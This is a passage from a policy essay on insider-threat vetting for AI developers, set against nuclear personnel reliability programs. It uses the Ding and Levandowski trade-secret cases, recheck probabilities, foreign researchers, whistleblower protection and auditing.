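In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In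 October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

Most of the nuclear checks would probably have missed him. Google hired him about three years before the first upload, so a background investigation might have found nothing wrong. None of these accounts mentions an earlier arrest or unusual debts. Restrictions on foreign employees would not have helped either, because he had become a permanent resident in 2021 and export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons.

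Regular rechecks could have helped only if one had happened at the right time. The uploads lasted 346 days. If rechecks came at fixed intervals and the uploads began at a random point between two of them, these are the chances that one would have fallen during the uploads:

| Time between rechecks | Chance of a recheck during the uploads |
|---|---|
| 12 months (HRP) | 95 percent |
| 13 months (SL5 draft, weight custodians) | 87 percent |
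| 18 months (SL5 draft, lowest level) | 63 percent |
| 3 years (NRC, critical jobs) | 32 percent |
| 5 years (NRC, most workers) | 19 percent |

Even at the right time, rechecking Ding's credit and criminal record would probably have found nothing. Asking him about second jobs and foreign travel might have revealed something, although he could have lied, and he might already have uploaded many of the files by then.

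Colleague reporting was the nuclear check with the best chance of catching Ding. Nuclear workers must report questionable activity, and it is easy to teach them that this includes a coworker asking someone else to swipe his badge. The intern may have seen Ding's request as a favor to a senior colleague, but with training might have recognized it as something to report. A reviewing official who followed up would then have learned that Ding was in China. A supervisor doing a yearly review might also have asked where he was.

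But the clearest evidence was Ding's uploads, which the nuclear programs don't look for. Software that detects confidential files going to a personal account could have raised an alarm in May 2022, before he had founded any company.

### Anthony Levandowski at Google

An older case involved no foreign country. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files shortly before he left in January 2016 to start a company that Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one trade secret, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his sentence.

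Levandowski had worked at Google for years, and questions about foreign influence would have been irrelevant. Colleague reporting might have worked here too, since Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, alleged in its lawsuit against Uber that he had told some colleagues he planned to "replicate" its technology at a competitor. An exit procedure that reviewed his recent downloads would have been a more reliable check, and RAND's level 2 includes exit procedures. The nuclear rules have nothing similar because they protect reactors, which departing workers can't take with them.

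Both men wanted to build businesses and left evidence behind. A professional spy would probably have been more careful, so these cases are more informative about ambitious employees than about foreign intelligence services.

### Losing foreign researchers

Critics reasonably worry that vetting will drive away foreign talent. A study cited by Just Security found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degrees in China, and that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. China is trying to recruit such researchers through its own programs.

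Even if everyone answers the same questions and no rule mentions nationality, screening will exclude mostly immigrants if the reviewing official counts each foreign contact against the person who discloses it. A researcher from Shanghai who phones her parents every Sunday has a foreign contact to disclose, while her colleague from Ohio may have none.

The company would do best to judge a foreign contact by what it involves. A salary from a Chinese military university should concern it far more than a researcher's ordinary weekly call to her parents abroad. The company can also limit the full questionnaire to the few people who could move model weights, grant access or disable safeguards, so that most foreign researchers never have to complete it.

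This doesn't work for every job. If the work involves technology under export controls, a Chinese national may need an individual license and, if so, must stay off that work until the government grants it. For weapons technology, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. RAND's level 5 would also keep foreign nationals away from the most sensitive insights. A company that aims for that level will lose some good people even if it improves its vetting.

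### Dissent and whistleblowers

A program that encourages people to report each other could also discourage them from speaking up. According to the federal guidance that the SL5 draft builds on, some insider crimes follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers". That description could fit a future thief, but it could also fit a safety researcher who has told her manager three times that a model isn't ready for release.

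If the company suspends her access, it removes the person most likely to find the problem, and her colleagues may become reluctant to raise concerns themselves. RAND's level 4 adds publication reviews and social media rules, which would give the company more ways to keep her quiet.

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act bars nuclear employers from retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to deal with such risks. An administrator who came across evidence of a cover-up might not be protected.

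A company can, on its own, tell staff in training that criticism of the company, contact with a regulator and union activity are not warning signs. If somebody reports a researcher within, say, six months of her making a safety complaint, a person outside her chain of command should handle the case. RAND places whistleblower protection at level 2, before the screening of new hires at level 3, and that seems the right order. People are also less likely to leak when they believe an internal complaint will get a fair hearing.

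### Employers who misuse the power

A company could use security as an excuse to get rid of an employee it dislikes for other reasons. The employee would find this hard to prove because the file is confidential. Nonunion AI staff would be as exposed to this as the nonunion nuclear workers Judge Posner worried about.

The SL5 draft's restrictions on former custodians carry a related risk. A company has good reason to care what its former engineers tell foreign governments, but it also has an interest in keeping them away from competitors, which California law generally doesn't let it do by contract. A security rule that stopped an engineer from joining a rival for two years would look much like a noncompete agreement.

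The nuclear programs offer partial remedies. HRP workers can question the witnesses against them at a hearing, and some power plant workers can take their cases to a panel with an independent member. An AI company could give its staff both rights. It could also keep paying employees in full during an inquiry, which would make a false accusation less harmful to them and more expensive for the company.

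### Auditing without a regulator

These protections depend on someone checking that the company follows them, and no agency has that job. A company might announce a strict policy and then let its star researchers skip the interviews. This worry is realistic because some nuclear sites did not fully follow their own programs even with federal oversight.

Supporters of vetting can answer that a program with a private auditor is better than none, and that waiting for Congress would leave the weights exposed. This argument is convincing for controls such as short access lists and two-person approval, which do employees little harm if the company runs them badly, but less so for shared denial records and inquiries into people's private lives, where employees bear most of the harm from a mistake. A company without a regulator could reasonably start with the access controls and hold back the shared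 records and private inquiries until someone outside the company has the power to correct its errors.
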